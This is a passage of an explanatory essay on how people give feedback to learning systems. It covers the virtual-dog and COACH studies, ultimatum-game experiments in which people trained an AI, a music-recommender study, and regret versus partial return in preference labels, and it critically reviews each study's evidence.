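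The experimenters told each trainer that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The experimenters measured each trainer's response to the first step of that episode, so all three groups were scoring the same move from the same square.

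| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before it and to punish it otherwise. The bad-dog group differed from each of the other two at p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons, and the other two didn't differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, because the response to an action depends on the learner's current policy. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers gave less feedback as a learner improved, but tired trainers would do that too. Fatigue can't easily explain why the same step drew praise in one group and punishment in another.

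The paper doesn't report how many people took part, but the averages, the spread of the responses and the test results suggest about 15 to 20 in each group. The claim that trainers of bad dogs gave positive feedback is weaker than it looks because it rests on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger.

It's less clear why the groups differed. All of them believed they were training the dog, so the experiment can't separate teaching from simple contrast with the dog's earlier behaviour. The experiment also varied two things together, what people had read about the dog's ability and what they had seen it do, so it can't say which of them mattered. (Experiments with rankings have since varied beliefs about the learner by themselves.)

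### How COACH reads feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that policy-dependent feedback is useful and that designers should build learners to take advantage of it. Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH, reads a score as a statement of how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does. In reinforcement learning this quantity is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

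Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the total to expect from following the current policy throughout. Suppose that walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour is worth 6 and the best route is worth 9. Then the advantage of each route depends on what the dog does now:

| Dog's current habit | V | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the best route |
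|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green | 0 | +6 | +9 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | +3 |
| Best route | 9 | −3 | 0 |

In the detour column, the feedback changes from praise to silence to punishment as the dog improves. A trainer who follows this pattern can reward a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and discourage it later. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy shaping. The trainer can also give larger rewards for larger improvements and stop praising an action once the dog does it reliably.

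COACH uses the trainer's feedback directly, making the action it refers to more likely when the feedback is positive and less likely when it is negative, in proportion to the size of the score. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the trainer's scores equal the advantage, the learner converges on a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would improve.

The dog experiment only partly supports this account of human feedback, because trainers' scores depended on the dog's history but did not match the advantage. If they had, trainers with an alright dog should have scored the alright route close to zero, because their dog always took it. Instead, they gave it the lowest average score of the three groups, well below zero. Perhaps they were scolding the dog for failing to improve. Or perhaps people judged the detour wrong because the instruction was to go as fast as possible, and were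 lenient only when the dog had behaved worse before.

MacGlashan and colleagues also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. TAMER is an older algorithm that treats each score as an example of how much reward the action deserves. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded it for arriving. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at the other behaviour that the trainer taught in parts.

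They traced some of TAMER's trouble to a decrease in the trainer's praise. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward. That reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying until moving forward looked better. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary trainers because the only trainer was a co-author who deliberately used strategies that COACH can exploit.

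### When it is safer to take people literally

A designer usually doesn't know whether people are teaching or just doing the task, and has to choose which to assume. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan took up this problem in 2019 and argued that taking people literally is the safer choice. To see why, let W be how well the learner ends up doing. Then

W(teacher, literal learner) ≥ W(non-teacher, literal learner) ≥ W(non-teacher, learner that assumes teaching).

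The first inequality holds because a teacher picks whatever works best on a literal learner, and just doing the task is always an option. The second holds because the literal reading is correct for a person who isn't teaching, so no other reading can do better on average. A learner that wrongly takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a non-teacher is teaching.

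In the grid with goals in the upper and lower right, a learner that expects perfect teaching assumes that nobody heading for the upper goal would go right first. If someone does, it gives the lower goal a 100% chance. But people who are only doing the task go right first half the time on their way to the upper goal, and the learner then gets their goal wrong. A literal learner would still give the upper goal a 36% chance. *Showing versus Doing* found that a standard program learned more from the show group than from the do group, so taking a teacher literally need not hurt learning.

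The argument depends on the teacher knowing that the learner takes feedback literally. TAMER took its trainer's scores literally, and it unlearned a behaviour because the trainer rewarded it as if it were a dog. The trainer could have avoided this by repeating the full burst of rewards, but someone who doesn't know how the algorithm works would have no reason to do so. Most labelers don't know how it works, and the first inequality offers no protection when the learner they imagine is very different from the real one.

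### Silence and partial credit

People also differ in how they give feedback, even when they want the same result. Some trainers mostly praise good actions and let mistakes pass, while others mostly punish mistakes and let good actions pass, so their silence means opposite things. If a trainer praises 90% of correct actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, silence follows 10% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones, which makes it eight times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. For a trainer who praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, silence is eight times as likely after a correct action.

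Robert Loftin and colleagues built a learner called SABL to deal with this. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL can learn how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment, which lets it treat silence as evidence. However, it assumes that feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy. A trainer who praises generously at first and stops once the dog has learned could mislead SABL into treating the later silence as disapproval.

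Scores for failed attempts vary just as much from person to person. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot's every attempt at the card game Set from 1 to 10. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and a player must find three cards that are all alike or all different on each feature. The board held 12 cards and only one correct set. The participants knew that the robot would not learn during the session but that their feedback would help it learn later.

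Nearly everyone gave a correct answer close to full marks, but they gave partial credit for different things. A wrong answer can include one or two cards from the correct set, and it can also satisfy the rules on some of the four features. The researchers fitted a formula to each person's scores and found that nine people gave credit only for correct cards, seven only for features and 20 for both. All three are sensible ways to mark a wrong answer.

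The researchers then trained a separate neural network on each person's formula, using ten million simulated boards of eight cards. On new boards, the networks found the correct set 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the worst to 100% for the best. The worst network was hardly better than guessing, which would succeed 1.8% of the time because there are 56 ways to pick three cards from eight. One possible reason is that a network can compute the feature score from the three chosen cards alone, but to count correct cards it must first locate the correct set. People familiar with machine learning did not produce significantly better formulas than anyone else.

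None of this requires people to adjust their scores to help the robot learn. The formulas ignored the robot's earlier attempts but still explained 84% of the variation in the average person's scores, which suggests that people mostly judged the current attempt. (The figure would probably be lower without the correct answers, which are easy to predict.) Georgiou and colleagues don't report a comparison that could show whether people rewarded progress. An answer with no correct cards that satisfied the rules on three features was the robot's first attempt on two boards and its fourth on another, where it followed steadily improving attempts. A trainer who rewards progress should score that answer higher when it came fourth.

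### Why a changed score may leave a ranking alone

If people raise their standards as a learner improves, scores from different times won't mean the same thing. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, looked for this in the scores 50 people gave to agents learning three video games, over five or ten minutes of training per game. Ji and Chen grouped short clips by how similar they looked and found that clips of near-identical behaviour often had very different scores. They think people reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal.

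This explanation is plausible, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that people were teaching. Ji and Chen also name fatigue, lapses of attention and noise as sources of inconsistent scores. Another possible source is that each clip covers only three consecutive images. In a game about finding treasure, entering a room for the first time may look the same in three images as entering it again after searching it, and an honest judge should score the two differently. Even if standards did rise, a judge can become stricter without thinking about what the agent will learn. Noise would push scores up about as often as down, so the evidence would be stronger if later scores for matching clips were consistently lower and fell fastest for the people whose agents improved most.

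Ji and Chen address this by turning the scores into comparisons. They take ten consecutive clips, about five seconds in total, and treat the higher-scored clip in each pair as the preferred one, or call it a tie if the scores are close. A person's standards can't change much in five seconds, so any slow drift affects both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher. For the 15 people who did best on a test of cognitive skill, agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the raw scores. With all 50 people, the agents trained on comparisons did slightly worse in one of the three games, until the researchers combined many people's judgements by voting. Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the short window and compared scores from the whole session.

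The dog example shows why comparisons help. As the dog improves, the detour's advantage falls from +6 to −3 and the best route's falls from +9 to 0, so the best route stays 3 points higher. Someone who gives policy-dependent scores would therefore rank the best route above the detour at every stage. The ranking goes wrong only if an engineer mixes scores from different stages, for example by comparing the detour's +6 when the dog was bad with the best route's 0 when the dog was good.

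So the result with the virtual dog could be sound and still imply no change in preference labels, if labelers see both options together. Comparing options is also different work from scoring them. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, had 144 people give feedback in several forms and found that some forms took more mental effort than others. Demonstrations and simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were among the least demanding.

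The trainers of the virtual dog saw only one route at a time, so they never had to make a choice like the one between the two parking clips, where the worse option is better for teaching.

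## Do people choose differently when told that an AI will learn from them?

The people who trained Sophie and the virtual dog all knew that they were teaching. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used a bargaining game to compare people who had heard that an AI would learn from them with people who hadn't. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, a computer scientist, and not the Mark Ho who worked on the virtual dog.)

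### Paying to reject a bad offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

In the ultimatum game, proposers offer about 40% of the money on average, and responders often reject offers below 20% or 30%. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. One prominent explanation for the rejections is that a low offer makes people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer. Rejections are useful to experimenters because they cost the responder money, so people who reject more offers when they think an AI is learning from them are paying to behave differently.

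Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people online, all as responders. Each person saw 24 offers from a $10 pot, 12 made by an AI and 12 by another person. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair. They randomly assigned people to two groups. They told 110 people that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. They told the other 103 about the follow-up session but not about any training.

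The rounds were otherwise nearly identical. An icon showed whether the partner was a person or an AI, the offer appeared ("I get $6 and you get $4"), and two seconds later the player could accept or reject it. People in the training group also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, first with the words "Offer used to train AI" and then in the corner of the screen beside the offer.

The training group rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), while the two groups accepted fair offers at about the same rate (p = 0.58). The gap between the groups was larger for unfair offers than for fair ones (F(1,211) = 8.97, p = 0.003). The test for this difference counts each person once, so correlated answers from the same person don't exaggerate the evidence. The researchers registered the study in advance and removed only four people, who had refreshed the page and seen both versions.

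The effect was modest: the test result for unfair offers implies a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. If acceptance rates in both groups roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the training group would accept fewer unfair offers than a random person from the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if training made no difference.

Rejecting offers also cost little. The computer picked one round at random and paid the player 5% of their earnings from it, so a $3 offer was worth 15 cents if that round was picked. Someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. The bonus rate in the follow-up session was 15%, so if the training raised the AI's later offers by an average of $1, the trainer would earn an extra 15 cents. A person who cared only about money could therefore have rejected low offers to earn more later.

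People may also have been more careful when they thought their answers mattered. Careless players sometimes accept offers they would normally reject, and vice versa. More care should therefore lower acceptance of offers that people mostly reject and raise acceptance of those they mostly accept. The first experiment's results roughly fit this explanation, since acceptance of fair offers may already have been too high to rise noticeably.

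### An AI that only other people will meet

A second experiment tested the investment explanation by adding a group with nothing to gain from training the AI. The analysis included 127 people who were told they would later meet the AI they were training, 107 who were told that only other participants would meet it, and 101 who were told nothing about training. The game and webcam icon were the same as before.

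Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each). The gaps were larger than in the first experiment, at about 0.62 standard deviations for people training the AI for themselves and 0.69 for people training it for others. The two training groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.69).

This time the training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, mostly because they rejected more offers of $4. A higher standard of fairness explains this better than extra care does, because $4 is still less than half the pot. Most people accept 40% of the pot in this game, so extra care should have raised acceptance of $4 offers. Treiman and colleagues don't say why the groups didn't differ in how often they accepted $4 offers in the first experiment.

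They conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they don't benefit themselves. The result does show that the effect can occur without a personal benefit, but it's weaker evidence that the benefit has no influence. With groups of this size, the data are compatible with a true gap between the two training groups of about 0.2 standard deviations in one direction or 0.3 in the other, and 0.3 is nearly as large as the effect in the first experiment.

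People who trained the AI for others may also have hoped for a favour in return. They knew there would be a follow-up session and may have assumed that other participants were training a fair AI for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version of the study in which people were told that no participant would encounter the AI. The results were very similar, so an exchange of favours is an unlikely explanation.

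### After the training stops

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from it.

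These five experiments probably include the two from 2023, because the earlier paper mentions a follow-up session without giving its results, and the later article reports a return session of that kind. The version that TRIADS describes is probably also among the five, since the 2023 paper contains only two experiments. The safest count is therefore five experiments that found the effect, all from one research group using one game.

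Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one the first time still behaved as they had before, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

Someone who rejects a low offer only to teach an AI has no reason to reject it once the AI has stopped learning. If the trainers had been making that calculation in each round, they should have gone back to accepting more of the low offers. Some may have wanted to be consistent, or having once thought of $3 as an insult, they may have found it hard to see it as 15 cents again. (People also chose whether to return, and those who did may have cared more about fairness than those who stayed away.)

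If the finding extends to paid labelers, it creates a practical problem for any company that asks the same contractors to produce training labels one month and evaluate the finished system the next. Telling them that the second task is only an evaluation may not bring back the answers they would have given before they trained the AI. The finding also means that experimenters shouldn't have the same people teach first and rate afterwards.

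### When rejecting also costs money later

In the 2023 experiments, a trainer who hoped to earn more later and a trainer who disliked unfairness both had reason to reject low offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having the AI learn to respond to offers instead of making them. In a follow-up session, either the trainers or other participants would make offers to it.

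Suppose the AI copies its trainer. Someone who accepts $2 now can offer the AI $2 later and keep $8. Someone who rejects everything below $4 will have to offer at least $4 and keep at most $6. Rejecting a $2 offer therefore costs the trainer $2 now and another $2 later. A person who wants as much money as possible should accept every offer, and has even more reason to do so when training the AI.

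Across three experiments, people training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. The table shows how rejecting offers affected the trainer's later earnings in each arrangement.

| What the AI will do later | Effect of rejecting low offers on the trainer's later earnings | What trainers did |
|---|---|---|
| Make offers to the trainer | Raises them | Rejected more unfair offers than people who weren't training |
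| Make offers to other people | None | Rejected more unfair offers than people who weren't training |
| Respond to the trainer's offers | Lowers them | Rejected unfair offers |
| Respond to other people's offers | None | Rejected unfair offers |

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. They define intuition as a quick response based on social norms, and deliberation as working out which answer earns the most.

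The results are hard to explain as people calculating their personal gain, but people may still have deliberated. Someone might think carefully about what kind of bargaining partner an AI should be, decide that it should stand up to stingy proposers, and reject low offers to teach it that. Such a rejection would be deliberate teaching, but it would look the same as a quick, indignant one.

People reject low offers even when no AI is involved, so rejections alone don't show that training an AI changed their choices. If trainers reject offers as often as everyone else when the AI is learning how to respond to them, they are answering as they always would. Only a higher rejection rate would mean that the prospect of teaching the AI made them stricter.

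Kool also seems cautious about the motive. Discussing the first experiment, he told TRIADS that people realize it's worth giving up a little money now to profit later. When the university later asked him about the five experiments, he said that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that taking part may have just brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives. In the same account, though, Treiman warns developers that people will intentionally change their behaviour when they know it will train AI.

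How to interpret a preference label depends on why people change their choices. If they work out how their labels will affect the AI, a researcher who knows what they believe about how it learns can predict how the labels will change, and correcting those beliefs should change the labels. If the mention of AI instead brings a norm to mind, the labels will shift towards whatever that norm favours, and will be closer to answers formed on the spot than to attempts to teach the AI. An accurate explanation of the training method may then do little to stop the shift.

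The 2023 participants had little to base a calculation on, because nobody told them how the AI would use their answers. It could have learned to earn as much as possible from people who punish low offers, to make offers that people consider fair, or to copy their responses. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would behave differently if they knew, and would become more punitive towards an AI trying to maximize its own earnings.

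### Likes and skips on a music player

Millions of people already use services that learn from what they click. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether users take this into account. They call a user naive if each response is simply the one that the user enjoys most at that moment. Let U(song, response) be how much the user gets out of responding to a song in a certain way. A naive user picks the response with the highest U for the current song. A strategic user instead maximizes the expected total

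U(song 1, response 1) + U(song 2, response 2) + … + U(song T, response T),

where the later songs depend on the earlier responses. With only one song, T = 1 and the two users behave identically. With more songs, a strategic user may skip a song she likes because she doesn't want twenty more like it. The same total describes teaching by a labeler who will have to live with what the system learns.

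A strategic user's behaviour, unlike a naive user's, should therefore depend on what information she believes the algorithm uses and on whether she will ever hear its recommendations.

Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. They analysed 657 after excluding people for technical trouble, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Half had read that the study was testing an algorithm that would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it aimed to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told one third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest received no such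 information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so participants' clicks did not affect which songs it chose.

People told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people told that listening time mattered. The group given no information fell in between, about three songs from each. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, so people seem to have assumed from experience that music services track likes, and to have used them less when told that something else counted more.

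The evidence on listening time is weaker. What people were told about the algorithm had no significant effect on average listening time. Someone trying to teach the algorithm through listening time would stay longer with good songs and leave bad ones sooner, so their times would vary more. Times did vary somewhat more in the group told about listening time and somewhat less in the group told about likes, but neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06 for both).

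The promise of personal recommendations had clearer effects. People who expected them gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues also found more likes and dislikes per song, so the increase was not only due to people skipping more and hearing more songs. They seem to have used the session to give the algorithm more information rather than to enjoy the music.

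The promise had a larger effect on people who used music services often. Frequent users gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, and infrequent users gave 1.5 more (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent users probably have more to gain from good recommendations, so this looks more like self-interested calculation than the bargaining results do. One reason may be that people share a norm of fairness they can readily apply to a $2 offer, but have no such norm for which songs to like. Teaching an algorithm one's own taste also does little for anyone else.

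But if people were using likes to teach, information about likes should have mattered most to those who would hear the recommendations. Cen and colleagues expected this but found no strong evidence of it. They suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm, and so used them more regardless of what they were told about the algorithm. The comparison group was also teaching in a sense, because they knew an algorithm would use their choices to learn the general population's tastes.

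The main results show how often people gave feedback, not whether that feedback was false. Someone who clicks "like" on every song they enjoy, instead of on half of them, is reporting the same taste more fully. Better evidence that people changed their verdicts comes from a survey after the experiment. Two participants described trying to steer the algorithm with a song by the punk band Blink-182, and one hated the song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Another participant sometimes withheld likes to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

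About 47% of participants said they tried to influence recommendations on their own accounts. The figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the written answers, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten attempts. The question also gave examples, such as giving a thumbs-up "just to tell Spotify" to play similar songs, which may have led people to remember doing it.

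### The webcam icon

In the bargaining experiments, only people in the training groups saw the webcam. Treiman and colleagues included it to remind people that an AI was learning from them, but a webcam also suggests that someone is watching. People who feel watched may reject an insulting offer because it is an easy way to seem principled.

The 2023 paper has no control for the icon. The group that trained an AI for others can't serve as one, because its members saw the same icon as the group that trained one for themselves. If the icon caused the whole effect, the two groups should have rejected unfair offers at about the same rate, and they did. Treiman and colleagues interpret this result as a concern for others, but it fits equally well with a concern for appearances. The effect's persistence in the second session doesn't rule this out, since people who became stricter because they felt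 watched could have kept the habit.

The 2025 experiments would have the same problem if their reminder looked similar, because rejecting an unfair offer looks principled whatever the AI is learning to do. A control group that sees the webcam with the words "Offer recorded for research" would address this problem, like the third group in the isolating design described earlier, in which engineers read the answers but no AI learns from them.

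The music experiment offers some indirect evidence. It used no webcam, and all the participants knew that the researchers were studying their behaviour, but a few sentences about the algorithm still changed what they did. So people can respond to the idea of a learning system without seeing a picture of a camera. But deciding when to click "like" reveals little about a person's character, so the experiment can't show that the icon had no effect on a choice about fairness.

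Cen and colleagues also address the worry that people were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They point out that each person saw only one of the two study descriptions, so nobody could easily guess the comparison. People who expected recommendations also used the pause, back and fast-forward controls more, although no instruction mentioned these. Responses also differed by age, with people under 35 mainly skipping more songs and those over 35 mainly giving more likes and dislikes and clicking more on other controls.

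These replies are good for the promise of recommendations but weaker for the information about likes, because telling people that the algorithm will give more weight to likes sounds a lot like asking them to use likes. The drop in likes among people who were told about listening time could have the same cause, if they took the sentence as a hint about which part of the player to concentrate on.

In the bargaining experiments, participants saw a reminder in all 24 rounds that an AI would learn from their choices. The effect could be smaller for a contractor who reads this once and then spends months labeling, unless choosing differently becomes a habit early on.

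### Accepting money and ranking outputs

A responder in the ultimatum game chooses between two options, for example accepting $2 while the proposer gets $8, or rejecting the offer so that both get nothing. A developer could fit the logistic formula to these choices. If people who weren't training an AI accepted 40% of $2 offers and trainers accepted 25%, the fitted value of such an offer, compared with getting nothing, would be ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 for the first group and ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 for the second. An AI fitted to the trainers' choices would overestimate how much people mind a $2 offer when they aren't training an AI.

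However, players in the game choose between payments to themselves, while a labeler compares two of the learner's outputs and gains nothing from either. Players may also reject an offer for revenge, but labelers have no comparable way to hurt whoever wrote a bad answer.

If revenge drove the rejections, people should probably have treated offers from humans and AIs differently. Neither of the 2023 experiments found a significant difference, although the first came close in one of the two analyses (p = 0.051). Results from other studies conflict. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI, in all five games tested. TechRound, a news site, describes an experiment in which 49.2% of people accepted 10 cents from a supposed AI and only 37.5% accepted the same offer from a human.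 Treiman and colleagues suggest that the partners in their own experiments, shown only as anonymous outlines, were too abstract to provoke much feeling. That would make revenge a less likely motive, but accepting an offer would still not be the same as giving a preference label.

The researchers limit their conclusions to situations that resemble the game. They also note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so the willingness to teach might disappear if it cost more than a few cents. That limit probably doesn't apply to labelers, who usually lose no money by choosing the worse of two outputs. On the other hand, the game involves one of the strongest norms, and most pairs of driving clips or written answers don't bring any such norm to mind.

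People can also change how often they reject offers without changing how they rank them. Suppose a labeler compares two proposals by an AI, one that gives her $2 and one that gives her $5. She should prefer the $5 whether she is reporting what she would rather receive or teaching the AI to be fair. Even if the rejections in all of these experiments really were attempts to teach the AI, her label could stay the same.

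The two aims would conflict if the labeler had to choose between a proposal that gives her $6 of the $10 and one that gives her $5. Someone reporting which she would rather receive should usually pick the $6, while someone teaching fairness should pick the even split. The original game can't detect this kind of teaching, because when a responder turns down $6, she and the AI both get nothing instead of an even split. An experimenter could test for it by using such pairs in the isolating design and asking every group, "Which offer would you rather receive?"

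## Do the question and the labeler's training change the ranking?

The wording of the question can also change people's answers. Someone may choose the $6 when asked which offer she would rather receive and the even split when asked which is fairer, whether or not an AI is learning from her. Similarly, when people compare clips of an agent's behaviour, the better clip could be the one in which more goes right or the one in which the agent makes better decisions. Researchers have written a formula for each meaning and tested whether they can get labelers to switch from one to the other.

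### Outcomes and decisions

The usual formula for segments compares their partial returns. For a segment with n steps,

partial return = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n,

where each r is the reward for one step. This counts only what happens during the segment. Knox and colleagues proposed comparing regret instead, which also takes account of where the agent starts and where it ends up. Let V*(s) be the total reward that an agent would still collect from situation s if it made the best possible decisions from then on. When every move has a certain outcome,

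regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

Regret is the reward that the agent has lost for good through its choices. It is zero if every move was the best available and positive otherwise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat a close relative as a formula of its own:

change in expected return = (partial return + V*(end)) − V*(start).

As long as outcomes are certain, this is regret with the sign reversed, so both rank segments in the same order.

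Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, each coin gives 1 and disappears when collected, and reaching the goal gives 50. Driving straight to the goal gives a total of 50 − 6 = 44. In segment A, the van takes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In segment B, it takes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
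|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Value of the final position | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

A's partial return is 2 higher than B's, so if people go by partial return, the logistic formula predicts that 88% of labels will favour A. If they go by regret, it predicts that 98% will favour B, because B's regret is 4 lower than A's.

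Training goes wrong if it assumes one of these formulas and people follow the other. Suppose people label by regret, so that B gets 98% of the labels, but the computer fits partial return. It then has to find rewards that make B's total 4 higher than A's. If it already has the right values for moves and the goal, it can only do this by making each coin worth −2. In the opposite case, people label by partial return and the computer fits regret. Each coin then has to be worth 4, and an agent trained on that reward would make a six-move detour to collect two coins. (For a single written answer with nothing after it, the formulas agree, so the choice matters mainly for behaviour that takes several steps.)

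Regret resembles the advantage in COACH, except that it compares each move with the best possible policy instead of the learner's usual behaviour. In the virtual dog example, the detour was worth 6 and the best route 9, so the detour's regret is 3 whether the dog has been behaving badly or well. A labeler who labels by regret therefore has no reason to change her labels as the learner improves.

### What people do without special instructions

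Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which formula describes people better. The van earns 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep, and either event ends the game. It loses 1 on an ordinary square and 2 on a brick one, while coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would find it hard to work out the best route.

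Workers on Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps, with the rewards described as dollars. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments, mostly three moves long. The researchers recruited 143 people, then dropped 58 who scored poorly on questions about the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. They kept 1,812 preferences from the remaining 50 people.

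Regret predicted these labels better than partial return, but still only roughly. Its average loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to assigning a typical label a probability of about 56%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The researchers deliberately included many pairs where the two formulas disagree, so the difference might be smaller on ordinary clips.

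A more direct check used pairs with the same gap in partial return. People's labels on these pairs still depended on how much each segment had improved the van's position, which shouldn't have happened if they cared only about partial return.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula, with separate weights for the value of the starting position, the partial return and the value of the final position. The weights would be −1, 1 and 1 if people judged by regret, and 0, 1 and 0 if they judged by partial return. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest was 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the rewards on the way, but they only partly corrected for where it started. A segment therefore got some credit for a good starting position, however the van was driven.

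Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, didn't improve any formula's predictions. One likely reason is that the researchers had already excluded people who got the most obvious comparisons wrong.

Knox and colleagues suspected that people could judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or screen design could influence which they judged.

### Fitting people to the formula

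When labels don't match a formula, researchers usually look for a better formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead propose changing how people label, so that their labels match whatever formula the training method uses. They argue that no formula will describe everyone exactly, and that developers may have good reasons to want a particular one. For example, partial return only requires adding up rewards, while regret requires repeatedly estimating the best possible play as the reward function changes.

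They also suggest collecting separate sets of labels under different formulas, because each set provides information the other lacks. Labels based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while labels based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

The experiments tested the proposal in the delivery game by showing people the relevant numbers, training them to use a formula and changing the question. Each had a control group, a group steered towards partial return and a group steered towards regret. One measure was the share of labels that went to the segment the formula ranked higher.

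In the experiment with numbers, everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group of 39 people saw each segment's partial return, another group of 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but many people evidently did. The share of labels matching partial return was 75% among people who saw it and 49% in the control group. For regret, the shares were 76% and 56%. Both differences were significant at p < 0.01.

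However, the groups labeled different mixes of pairs. A second round of data collection added pairs in which one segment ended early because the van had reached the goal or a sheep. These pairs supplied 46% of the labels in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but 21% in the control group. If they were easier to label, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the numbers. But the difference in mix can't explain the whole effect. Even if the control group had matched the formula on every one of these pairs, giving it the same mix as the other groups would have raised its shares to only about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret.

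So people readily change their standard when the screen makes another one easy to apply. Developers can't use this method in practice, because they would need the true reward function to calculate the numbers, and they collect labels to find that function.

### Teaching people a formula

Developers could use training because it doesn't require the true reward function when people label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to calculate a segment's "score so far", its partial return. They taught another ten to calculate its "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both segments in a pair started from the same square, so the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret.

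People calculated these numbers for several segments and then practised on three sets of six pairs, with feedback on the last two sets. Before the last set, they also learned what to ignore. For example, the partial-return group learned to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later when choosing a path. Ten people in the control group learned the game but no formula for comparing clips.

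In the partial-return group, 76% of labels matched partial return, compared with 54% in the control group. In the regret group, 75% matched regret, compared with 69% in the control group. Both differences were significant at p < 0.01 in the researchers' main test. The trained groups also answered different questions from the control group, so training alone may not explain the differences. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return group had to say which path had the highest score so far. A group that answered this second question without training would show how much the training added.

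After labeling, the researchers reminded people of the rule they had learned and asked how often they agreed with it, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". People trained on regret averaged 6.3, and people trained on partial return averaged 4.2. Many in the second group had learned to follow a rule they only half accepted. Their labels matched the formula more closely but were a worse guide to which path they thought was better.

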